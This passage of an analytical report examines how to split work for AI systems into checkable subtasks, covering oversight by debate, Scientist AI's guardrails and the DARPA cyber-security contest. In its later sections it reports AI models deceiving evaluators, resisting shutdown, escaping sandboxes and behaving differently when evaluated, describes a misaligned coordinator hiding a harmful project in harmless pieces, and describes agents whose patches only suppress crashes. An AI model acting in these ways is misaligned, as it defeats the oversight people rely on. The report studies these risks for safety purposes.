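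When the thing sought is that rare, the coordinator needs to look at every case, which usually means using an automatic detector. False alarms then outnumber the real finds, as they did with the hidden launchers in the first section. Let b be the base rate, f the false alarm rate, and s the detector's sensitivity, the share of real violations that it catches. The chance that an alarm is real is

s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b)).

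Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent checks 10,000 cases, 5 of which are real violations. On average, it catches 4.75 of the violations and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,995 harmless cases. Only about 4.5 percent of its roughly 105 alarms are real.

The usual remedy is a second check on the alarms. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it cuts the 100 false alarms to about one and keeps about 4.5 of the real violations, so most of the remaining alarms are real. If the two detectors share half their false alarms, about 50 remain. If the second is a copy of the first, it flags the same 100 harmless cases again, and the coordinator gains nothing.

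Independence matters as much for repeated checks as it did for voting. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, only 1 percent of errors get past both, but if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, at least 5 percent do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar point about assessing whether an AI system is safe. The assessment combines several pieces of research, and anyone who wrongly treats the errors in that research as independent will be too confident in the conclusion.

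### People and weaker models as checkers

Many pieces have no proof, test or known answer, so somebody has to read them and judge. This gets harder when the AI system that did the work can draw on more knowledge than the person or model checking it. Debate could help the checker. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. This setup is meant to get each debater to point out the other's mistakes.

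*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of right answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Accuracy in that group did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

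So debate helped, while one-sided advice did not. But tossing a coin would have been right 50 percent of the time, and 57.6 percent is far too low for a check on anything important. The participants started below 50 percent partly because the researchers had about half of them begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting did somewhat better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

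Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. None of the methods for combining several AI judges improved accuracy significantly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may partly explain the mixed results. The researchers used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where they could verify every answer. One strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model criticized or endorsed the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tried. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

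In three of the five pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after hearing from the critic, treating the critic's opinion as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a coordinator can measure whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks its claims. A single critique also worked about as well as a longer exchange, and it uses less compute.

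The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 percent worse. A likely danger is that a judge who sees the models agree has little reason to look for a mistake they share.

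*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases a guarantee for such judgments on two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim even when the person does it properly, and how often the person does it wrong. Suppose these are 20 and 10 percent. A false claim then gets through one round of checking at most 30 percent of the time, and if the rounds fail independently, it gets through three rounds less than 3 percent of the time. The guarantee depends on accurate values for both rates, which someone has to measure for each kind of work.

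### Checking an argument one step at a time

Even if a coordinator can check every piece, the whole may still be wrong. Ought (2020), the nonprofit behind the relay of programmers, studied this with arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants each saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid.

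Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 individual judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When participants saw only a claim and no evidence, they did no better than chance.

With the evidence split into steps and the most favorable rule for combining the judgments, Ought accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. It also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A system that rarely accepts false claims but rejects more than half of the true ones could still be useful for security work. However, Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and other rules gave very different results. A more moderate rule accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended on how much weight the most skeptical participants received.

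In eight of those nine cases, the participants didn't notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. These seem to support the claim, and the participants who checked the last step, from the subclaims to the claim, didn't notice the gap.

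The rules of the experiment made this harder to catch than necessary, because the second expert could answer only with quotations and so couldn't write "there is no evidence for this". Ought proposed allowing written explanations but did not test that. Still, the same thing could easily happen in real work. Inspectors might check every site on a government's list and correctly report no violation at any of them, while the violation is at a site that isn't on the list.

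Ought planned to try larger arguments and longer texts. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) summarized the results. Wei Dai then called them inconclusive and asked whether more were coming. Ought's list of the project's work includes later software and a tutorial, but no further experiment of this kind.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Anyone who read the whole review could have found the flaws in Ought's arguments. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a worse problem that had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

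In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime. The number has several hundred digits and is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its two factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater splits the claim into 1,000 subclaims, each stating that the number has no factors in a certain range. If the ranges stop at the number's square root, exactly one subclaim is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one it is without finding a factor.

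Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the honest debater still has to guess which way to go at every level. A judge who checks a few subclaims will almost certainly pick true ones. Long honest arguments can look the same to the judge as dishonest ones, with one debater admitting that some step might be wrong and the other insisting that one is. The judge can't keep liars from winning by rejecting all such arguments without also rejecting many true claims.

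Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial way out. They change what the honest debater has to do:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator does not have to find the flaw, and only gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim whose probability is supposedly wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
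4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns points for spotting errors in the estimator's probabilities. In the example with 1,000 ranges, the estimator can give each subclaim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only a thousandth and the prover earns almost nothing. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't do better by choosing more carefully.

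More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average gains small without needing vastly more computation. But the number of subclaims at each level has to stay small, because their bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is that number. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ · ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

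For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be worthless before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of ten subclaims that must all be true, the doubts about each one add up, and ρ is 10.

This matters because the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. After five rounds, that is about 1 in 4,000 for ρ = 4 and 1 in a million for ρ = 10. The estimator must be precise enough to keep a liar's gains below this reward, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the precision. Long chains in which every link matters therefore soon require too much computation to check this way. The method rejects even a true claim if no sufficiently stable argument for it exists.

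Three additional authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. They corrected the definition of stability to fix it in a revision dated July 2026.

The proof also assumes that the prover and the estimator have similar knowledge. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Irving agreed that a much stronger prover could hide flaws from a weaker estimator, and that a consistent bias in human judgment could break the method. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often real questions have stable arguments. Several independent lines of evidence can provide a stable argument, but people may not be able to tell whether their evidence is independent.

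Barnes praised the theory but didn't think it solved her original examples. That seems right, because the honest argument in those examples was itself long and fragile, and the new method rejects such arguments. It would also reject many arguments in governance. For example, the case that a country is secretly building a weapon may rest on a single defector whose account ties all the other evidence together.

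In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to play the prover and the estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models did not reliably improve at either role. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator often gave probabilities near 50 percent. They call the failure structural, but they also attribute it to small models and short debates, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Their results are weak evidence about what larger models could learn.

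### Results that resist every check

Some results can't be checked in any of the six ways, no matter who produced them. The simplest case is a claim about something nobody can ever observe, such as how a rival government would have reacted to a warning that was never sent.

In other cases the answer arrives too late. A plan for stockpiling vaccines is really tested only in the next pandemic, when changing it will no longer help much. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability estimate was good. If a forecaster gives a war a 10 percent chance and it breaks out, the forecast may still have been good. Finding out takes many similar forecasts, which is difficult for catastrophes because they are rare.

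A check that worked last year may not work now if an opponent has adapted to it. A detector might catch 95 percent of the smuggling methods in its test set and none of the methods that smugglers invent after learning how it works. Random audits hold up fairly well as long as the opponent can't predict or influence the sample. Proofs hold up best because they cover every move the specification allows, but a clever attacker will look for a move the specification left out.

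Finally, people may disagree about what a right answer would be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment should count as evidence about whether an AI system is secretly scheming against its developers. Experts can agree on every fact about the experiment and still weigh it differently. Splitting the question up is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but experts are still likely to judge some of the parts differently.

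## Who combines the pieces: bounded tools or agents

The result of a subtask can pass every check even if the subtask was the wrong one to assign. The coordinator has to choose the subtasks, notice when the plan has gone wrong and combine the results. The coordinator can be a person, a fixed program or an AI system, and each has a different weakness.

### A person, a program or a model

A human coordinator is the easiest to trust but also the slowest. If a monitoring task produces 1,000 results, a person who spends one minute on each needs almost 17 hours, and a network attack can be over long before that. As the work grows, the coordinator also becomes less competent. Without time to read the results, they rely on summaries, and whatever wrote those, probably another AI system, largely determines what they notice. This also removes some of the reason to trust a human coordinator, because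 a person who approves several hundred recommendations a day can't be judging many of them.

A fixed program removes the delay by handing out subtasks according to rules that people wrote in advance. Engineers can read and test the rules, and a persuasive message from a worker can't change them. Large websites already run on many small programs that each handle one kind of request and keep no memory of earlier ones. A program also coordinated the million-move Towers of Hanoi run. Some teams in the DARPA software-security contest, which the next section covers, used programs to pass work between language models and older tools.

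People can trust the program to follow its rules, but not to do the job in situations its programmers didn't foresee. Suppose it compares the launchers that an image system marks in photographs with a country's declared sites. If the government starts hiding launchers in ordinary freight trucks, the image system marks nothing new, the program finds no mismatch, and every weekly report shows full compliance.

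An AI coordinator might notice from the freight trucks that deliveries to one base had doubled, then drop the original plan and order different photographs. To do that, it would need access to all the information, a record of what it had already tried, and the authority to assign new tasks. A system with all of these is a general agent, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

Splitting the work can make an untrustworthy coordinator harder to catch. Workers can do a self-contained subtask without knowing whether it helps to defend a network or to attack one. An AI coordinator with bad aims could therefore split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces that would each pass their checks.

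Mixed designs can avoid some of this by making planning a subtask. A model receives the goal, proposes how to split the work, and stops. A person then reads the plan, and a fixed program carries it out. The model needs no access to anything beyond the goal, and the person reads one plan instead of a thousand results. Drexler's open agency separates planning from execution in a similar way. He points out that a plan has to be explicit for other components to carry it out, and that people can reject plans that come with poor explanations. But a person has to read each revision, so the plan can't change at machine speed. This makes the design better suited to treaty monitoring than to defending a network under attack.

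### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the main design for a powerful AI system that has no agency. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, proposed it with colleagues and then founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace agency to three properties: intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers of a rogue agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very limited affordances and no goals.

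Its output is a probability. If an inspector asks whether a building is a missile plant, the answer might be 0.3. Someone else has to decide whether to inspect it.

Scientist AI is therefore non-agentic but not narrow, since it should be able to answer questions about anything. Many of its answers also can't be checked, for the same reasons that any forecast of a rare event can't be. The case for trusting it depends mostly on how its developers would train it.

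In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out what that training must achieve. Ordinary language models learn to predict what people write, and people often write to persuade, flatter or deceive. To keep a model from picking up those aims, the developers would first convert the training data into statements that separate claims from facts. "The ministry said that the site is a factory" would count as an observation, while "the site is a factory" would remain an open question. Only things like measurements, proofs and completed computations would count as direct facts.

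A model called the Predictor then learns to estimate the Bayesian posterior of each open statement, which is the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting assumptions. A second model, the Explainer, suggests other relevant statements, such as "the site has bought rocket fuel", and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too. An inspector can read these statements to see what the answer depends on.

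The developers must also ensure that no consequence of an answer affects the training, a condition called consequence invariance. Drexler's remedy for manipulative advisers bases the system's reward on how things would turn out if the client followed the advice, but the Predictor's training doesn't reward outcomes. If its forecast of a coup helps cause the coup, the current model is not rewarded for having been right. Later events can enter the data for a future model, but only as ordinary records.

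A developer could easily break this rule by accident, for example by keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release, because a version can score well by influencing the events it forecasts. Keeping the version whose forecasts customers liked best, as most companies naturally would, would also break the rule.

### Where the agency goes

The Predictor only estimates probabilities, so something else has to act on them. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs in a scaffold, code outside the Predictor that people can read and audit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits, the likely harms and the uncertainty, and the scaffold uses these estimates to decide whether to install it. Scientist AI therefore still needs a coordinator, which is a program that queries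 a very capable forecaster. The forecaster can consider possibilities that the programmers never thought of, as long as the program's queries cover them.

The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Let H be a harm that the designers have specified, and let Q be the Predictor's estimate of its probability. The guardrail withholds an answer if

logit Q(H if released) − logit Q(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose α is 0.5 and the estimated chance of harm is 0.1 percent if the answer is withheld. An answer that raises the chance to 0.2 percent changes the logit by 0.69, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance to 0.15 percent changes the logit by only 0.41 and gets through.

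However, if ten answers each raise the odds of harm by half, together they multiply the odds by about 58, and the chance of harm rises from 0.1 percent to about 5.5 percent. The guardrail passes all ten. Bengio and colleagues recognize that individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work. Ought's participants had the same difficulty when they approved each step of an argument but missed the gap in the argument as a whole.

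The scaffold sometimes has to choose between forecasts that would each prove accurate if published. Suppose that publishing a 20 percent chance of war would calm both sides enough to make that forecast accurate, while publishing an 80 percent chance would alarm them enough to make that one accurate. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule, such as publishing the forecast with the lower predicted harm. That is a decision to steer events, and although people can read the rule, they still have to agree on what counts as harm.

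### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C · R. They group randomly initialized models by how well they meet the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

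The proof is only a few lines because the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If the misjudgments were independent and each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

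This figure is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure still misrepresents how neural networks fail, because a network applies what it has learned to all similar cases. A network that has wrongly learned that gradual flattery is harmless will misjudge thousands of messages in the same way, just as a copied detector repeats the original's false alarms. An estimate of C or R has to allow for these repeated mistakes.

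The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, systems in which several Predictors interact, or agents that use the Predictor as a component. The last gap is large because the Predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have a program carry out the answers. They proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and said laws and treaties would also be needed.

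### What LawZero has built

The 2025 plan had two stages. In the short term, the researchers would adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the risks of other systems' actions. The guardrail could be ready sooner, but it would retain some problems from the original model's training. In the long term, they would train a new model from scratch, with stronger safety guarantees.

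Most of what LawZero has published about Scientist AI is theory. The 2026 paper describes what converting the data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method, and it leaves the main experimental tests to future work. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models. When researchers interfered with a sentence in a text inside the network, the models could identify which sentence it was. That bears on whether a model could detect that it was in training, but the experiments didn't test the Predictor.

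In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' systems.

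Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. Until someone pays for that training, the most capable agents will have no guardrail of this kind that is at least as smart as they are.

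### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that a system limited to giving answers will lose out to one that acts. One reason is speed, since a person has to read a tool's advice and carry it out. The other is that acting makes a system better at thinking, because it can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and which calculation deserves more time. An image system that can order a second photograph from a better angle will find more launchers than one that has to label whatever arrives. If he is right, developers will turn tools into agents even if nobody wants agents for their own sake.

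The commercial part of this prediction has held up well. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. Turning a tool into an agent also takes little extra work, because the expensive part is training the model, and a single programmer can write the loop that feeds the model's answers back to it as instructions.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer the claim about thinking. A predictor can estimate how much each possible photograph or experiment would reveal, and a simple program can then pick the most informative one. This gives the system much of the benefit of choosing its own data while keeping the goal in code that people can read. An agent trained on the entire job might still do better, and settling the question would require a direct comparison.

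Drexler replies that in large projects, merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque agent would have serious drawbacks and would only seem simpler. He also notes that language models became broadly capable by learning to predict text, without pursuing goals. They can generate many plans, and people can throw most of them away.

That described language models better when he wrote it. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, but developers usually give it some through further training on instructions and human approval. Drexler's point about large projects still holds, because a company may want separate auditors however capable its planners are. The point is weakest for fast work such as network defense, where waiting for an auditor may mean losing the network.

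### General models in narrow slots

Foundation models have made Drexler's original picture of a separate system for each task less plausible, because adapting a large model already trained on broad data is much cheaper than training a new one from scratch. The "translator" or "launcher detector" in a workflow is now likely to be a model that can also write software and make plans.

Running costs, however, favor small specialized models. Suppose a general model labels photographs for one cent each, and a small model trained to copy it on this task alone does so for a hundredth of a cent. Labeling 100 million photographs then costs $1 million with the general model and $10,000 with the small one. At that scale, developers have a good reason to build a system whose abilities are actually narrow instead of giving a general model a narrow task. Bengio and colleagues mention this kind of copying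 as one way to restrict an AI system's intelligence.

Building a small model would save little for roles like coordinating an investigation or drafting a response to a violation, because this work happens rarely, differs each time and draws on broad knowledge. General models will probably fill these roles, even though a narrow system would help most there because these roles have the most influence over the result.

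### Does the restricted side lose?

Some critics argue that caution would be fatal. A government that gives its AI systems only tiny subtasks, without context or network access, gives up much of the value of advanced AI, which is its ability to handle vague problems that span many fields. A rival that lets its systems see everything and act freely could win even with somewhat weaker models. A hostile AI system might also learn how the restricted systems behave and exploit whatever they can't respond to.

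The restrictions also have benefits. When a system made of separate parts fails, engineers can often find the faulty part, fix it and test it again. An unrestricted agent that keeps changing as it learns is much harder to repair, and a government may not dare to use it for anything important. Restriction doesn't always hurt performance, either. In the coordination experiments, splitting the work raised performance on some tasks and lowered it on others.

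The critics' argument is strong for cyber defense, where restriction is dangerous because a defender must answer attacks within seconds. But it is weak for much of treaty monitoring. An inspector comparing photographs with declarations isn't racing the other government's AI, and can take an extra week to have the results checked.

It also assumes that one side has to beat all the others. Drexler wants many systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, so that no single AI has to dominate the world. He concedes that this may require human coordination that is hard to secure. A state that expects its rivals to ignore the restrictions has a strong reason to drop its own.

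### Outside the assignment

Be Giant reports that in controlled tests, leading AI models have deceived their evaluators, maneuvered to avoid shutdown, and escaped from their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) to hack into other organizations. The article mentions these cases only in passing and gives no rates, so they don't show how common such behavior is.

An agent might stay within its limits when a coordinator gives it a test task, then exceed them in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models could recognize an evaluation and adjust their behavior to it.

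The escapes are a problem for any design that relies on keeping workers isolated, since a coordinator can't assume that a worker is isolated just because the plan requires it. Very small steps may still be safer, because a worker that can only return a single move, as in the Hanoi run, has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent with tools and a long task.

A general agent keeps its other capabilities when it is given a narrow task. Telling it to label photographs and do nothing else restricts it only as far as it follows the instruction. A small image model that can only return labels cannot break into another company, whatever its instructions say. If the task requires a general agent, the limits must come from outside the agent, through restricted network access, few permissions and monitoring that it can't switch off. Someone also has to test those limits against an agent that is trying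 to get past them.

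## Finding and patching software flaws

Of the four kinds of work, software security is best suited to being split into narrow, checkable tasks, because anyone can run a program and see whether it fails. But a flaw stays dangerous until every affected machine has the fix, and the steps involved in delivering the fix are harder to check and speed up than finding flaws.

### One flaw, nine steps

Suppose that the X-ray viewers in many hospitals use the same free image library, and that the library doesn't check whether the size stated in a picture file is correct. A file with a false size makes the library write to memory it shouldn't touch, which might let an attacker take over the viewer. A few volunteer maintainers decide which changes go into the library. Removing the flaw takes nine steps.

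| Step | What checks the result | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find suspicious code | The proof in step 2 | Flaws that the search overlooked |
| 2. Prove that the flaw is real | Running the library on a file that makes it crash | Real flaws for which nobody has found such a file |
| 3. Judge how serious it is | An expert's opinion | How hospitals actually use the library |
| 4. Write a patch (a repair) | The tests in step 5 | Whatever those tests miss |
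| 5. Test the patch | Rerunning the crashing file and the library's own tests | Behavior that no test covers |
| 6. Have a maintainer accept it | The maintainer's own reading | Errors that a tired volunteer overlooks |
| 7. Release a new version | An automatic build and a digital signature | Tampering with the build system itself |
| 8. Carry the patch to older versions | The same tests, if they run there | Places where the old code works differently |
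| 9. Install it on every affected machine | A scan for the old version | Machines that nobody has listed |

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 need little information beyond the code, so a coordinator can give them to a worker that knows nothing about hospitals. Step 3 depends on facts outside the code, such as whether a stranger can send pictures to the viewer. The last four steps require somebody to use authority over a project or access to a machine, and each check covers only part of what could go wrong.

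### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see how much of this work machines could do. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source projects, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Most were new flaws based on old ones, so that the language models couldn't simply remember the answers.

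The contest covered finding, proving, patching and testing flaws, but not persuading maintainers to accept patches or updating machines. A system earned one or two points for a proof (an input that makes the program fail) and three to six for a working patch. It could also earn points for judging other tools' warnings and for grouping the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw. Late answers earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its total.

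The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That is 86 and 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. A flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so no single system did as well as these totals suggest. The teams spent an average of about $152 per competition task, but a task could fail, so this is not the cost of a working patch.

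The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study based on the teams' code and the contest database, counts 25 flaws and 12 patches. By either count, the systems patched a smaller share of these flaws than of the planted ones they found.

All seven teams used roughly the same steps for patching. Each system looks for the cause, generates a patch and tests it, going back if the test fails. It then removes duplicates and submits. The teams differed a good deal in how they divided the work. The table shows the five highest scorers.

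| Team | How it divided the work | Final score | Patches judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | Many independent flaw finders that shared promising inputs, and eight different patching agents | 392.8 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | A fixed workflow of well-defined subtasks, with language models only where older tools fell short | 219.4 | 79.2% |
| Theori | Agents with a lot of freedom, working from a shared list of suspected flaws | 210.7 | 31.7% |
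| Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate strategies, each a small program of its own | 153.7 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 53 components started as needed by a custom coordinator | 135.9 | 100% |

Trail of Bits came closest to splitting the work into narrow, checkable tasks. Its patching system passed each flaw through four agents, which in turn analyzed the cause, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and reviewed any failure. The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed mid-tier ones are enough once a problem is well divided. Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits if it hadn't lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions. Shellphish's perfect record is probably due in part to strict filtering and to which flaws it happened to patch.

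Breakdowns account for most of the gap in scores, so the ranking is not a reliable measure of the designs. Trail of Bits and Theori both did worse partway through the contest, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause was Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic. Compiling it for the contest filled about a terabyte of disk space, which can crash a system that doesn't manage its disks carefully. Lacrosse, which came last, lost its main scheduling computer when the machine ran out of memory, and its whole output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Another team found and proved flaws very well but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches.

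So the individual subtasks often worked, but the software connecting them failed. To measure how hard the subtasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran basic tools on the same flaws in a laboratory. One was fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many varied inputs until it crashes. Fuzzing alone proved 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, correctly patched 33 when given a proof of each. A system that reliably combined tools at this level would have finished in the top three.

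Language models helped most where fuzzing is weak. Some flaws can be triggered only by input in a complicated format, which random variation almost never produces. A model can read the code and work out the format. Models also did well when a flaw was somewhere in a recent change and they could read just that change, because the organizers had in effect already done part of the work of splitting the task.

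The contest also showed that a check can confirm real flaws without being able to rule out false ones. The organizers sent the systems 13 warnings like those from an automatic code scanner, eight real and five false. Teams that relied on proofs could confirm a real warning by matching it to a crash but couldn't reject a false one. Teams that let a language model decide could judge all 13, and the best two got 10 and 9 right. Similarly, a maintainer who can't reproduce the flaw in a doubtful report hasn't shown that the report is false.

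### When a patch passes and is still wrong

Zhang and colleagues had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check in their laboratory runs. Of these, 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 percent) and 26 of a simpler patching agent's 57 (46 percent) were wrong. Among the more accurate finalists, 16 to 21 percent of patches were wrong. Those teams tested each patch against several crashing inputs, kept fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes, or asked a language model to criticize the patch.

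One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Others put a fixed limit on an endless loop, so the program stopped without doing its job. Endless loops were hard for all the systems. Every finalist and both laboratory agents failed on seven of the Java flaws, four of which were endless loops. The patching systems relied heavily on the record a crash leaves of where the program failed, and a program that hangs provides much less information.

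Newer models patch more flaws correctly. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of the winning team gave the same 63 flaws to ten combinations of agent software and model available that February, then read all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. About 20 percent of their passing patches were wrong, compared with about 40 percent for the weakest combination. The most common mistake was fixing the flaw but damaging something else, followed by suppressing the crash without fixing its cause.

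A real flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how the second mistake happens. In a rare case, mruby's compiler packed a function's arguments wrongly, and another part of mruby crashed when reading them. The developers corrected the packing, while an AI agent added a guard where the crash occurred, which stopped that crash but left the arguments wrong. The agent's patched version could then give a wrong answer without warning, and other routines that read arguments the same way had no guard.

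*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness with 213 patching tasks in which the right fix lies outside the functions that the crash record names. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were close copies of the patch that the developers had published. To keep agents from relying on memory, Shen, Li and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding lines.

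Each patch was then judged in three stages. The top three of 11 agents stopped the original crash in more than 97 percent of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75 and 82 percent when the patches also had to stop other crashing inputs that triggered the same flaw, and to about half when the patched program also had to behave properly on harmless inputs. There were 67 tasks that every agent failed, and bigger budgets didn't help.

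The last of these checks is the most valuable and the hardest to use in practice. Shen and colleagues compare the agent's program with one that contains a known good patch, which doesn't exist for a new flaw. Someone fixing a new flaw can instead compare the patched program with the unpatched one on harmless inputs, which would catch the damaged picture edges. In the mruby case, though, the unpatched program was sometimes wrong without crashing, so agreement with it would have been misleading.

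### The FLAWED study

The most pessimistic figures come from a paper by the password-manager company 1Password, which calls AI patches "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", or FLAWED. News coverage reported that half of AI patches don't work, which is fair but incomplete, because the result depends on the study's design.

The researchers chose six serious flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser. Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the paper, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that each flaw had to be less than about two months old, so that no model could have learned the fix in training. Each complete fix also required changes in several files, functions or code paths, which couldn't safely be made one at a time.

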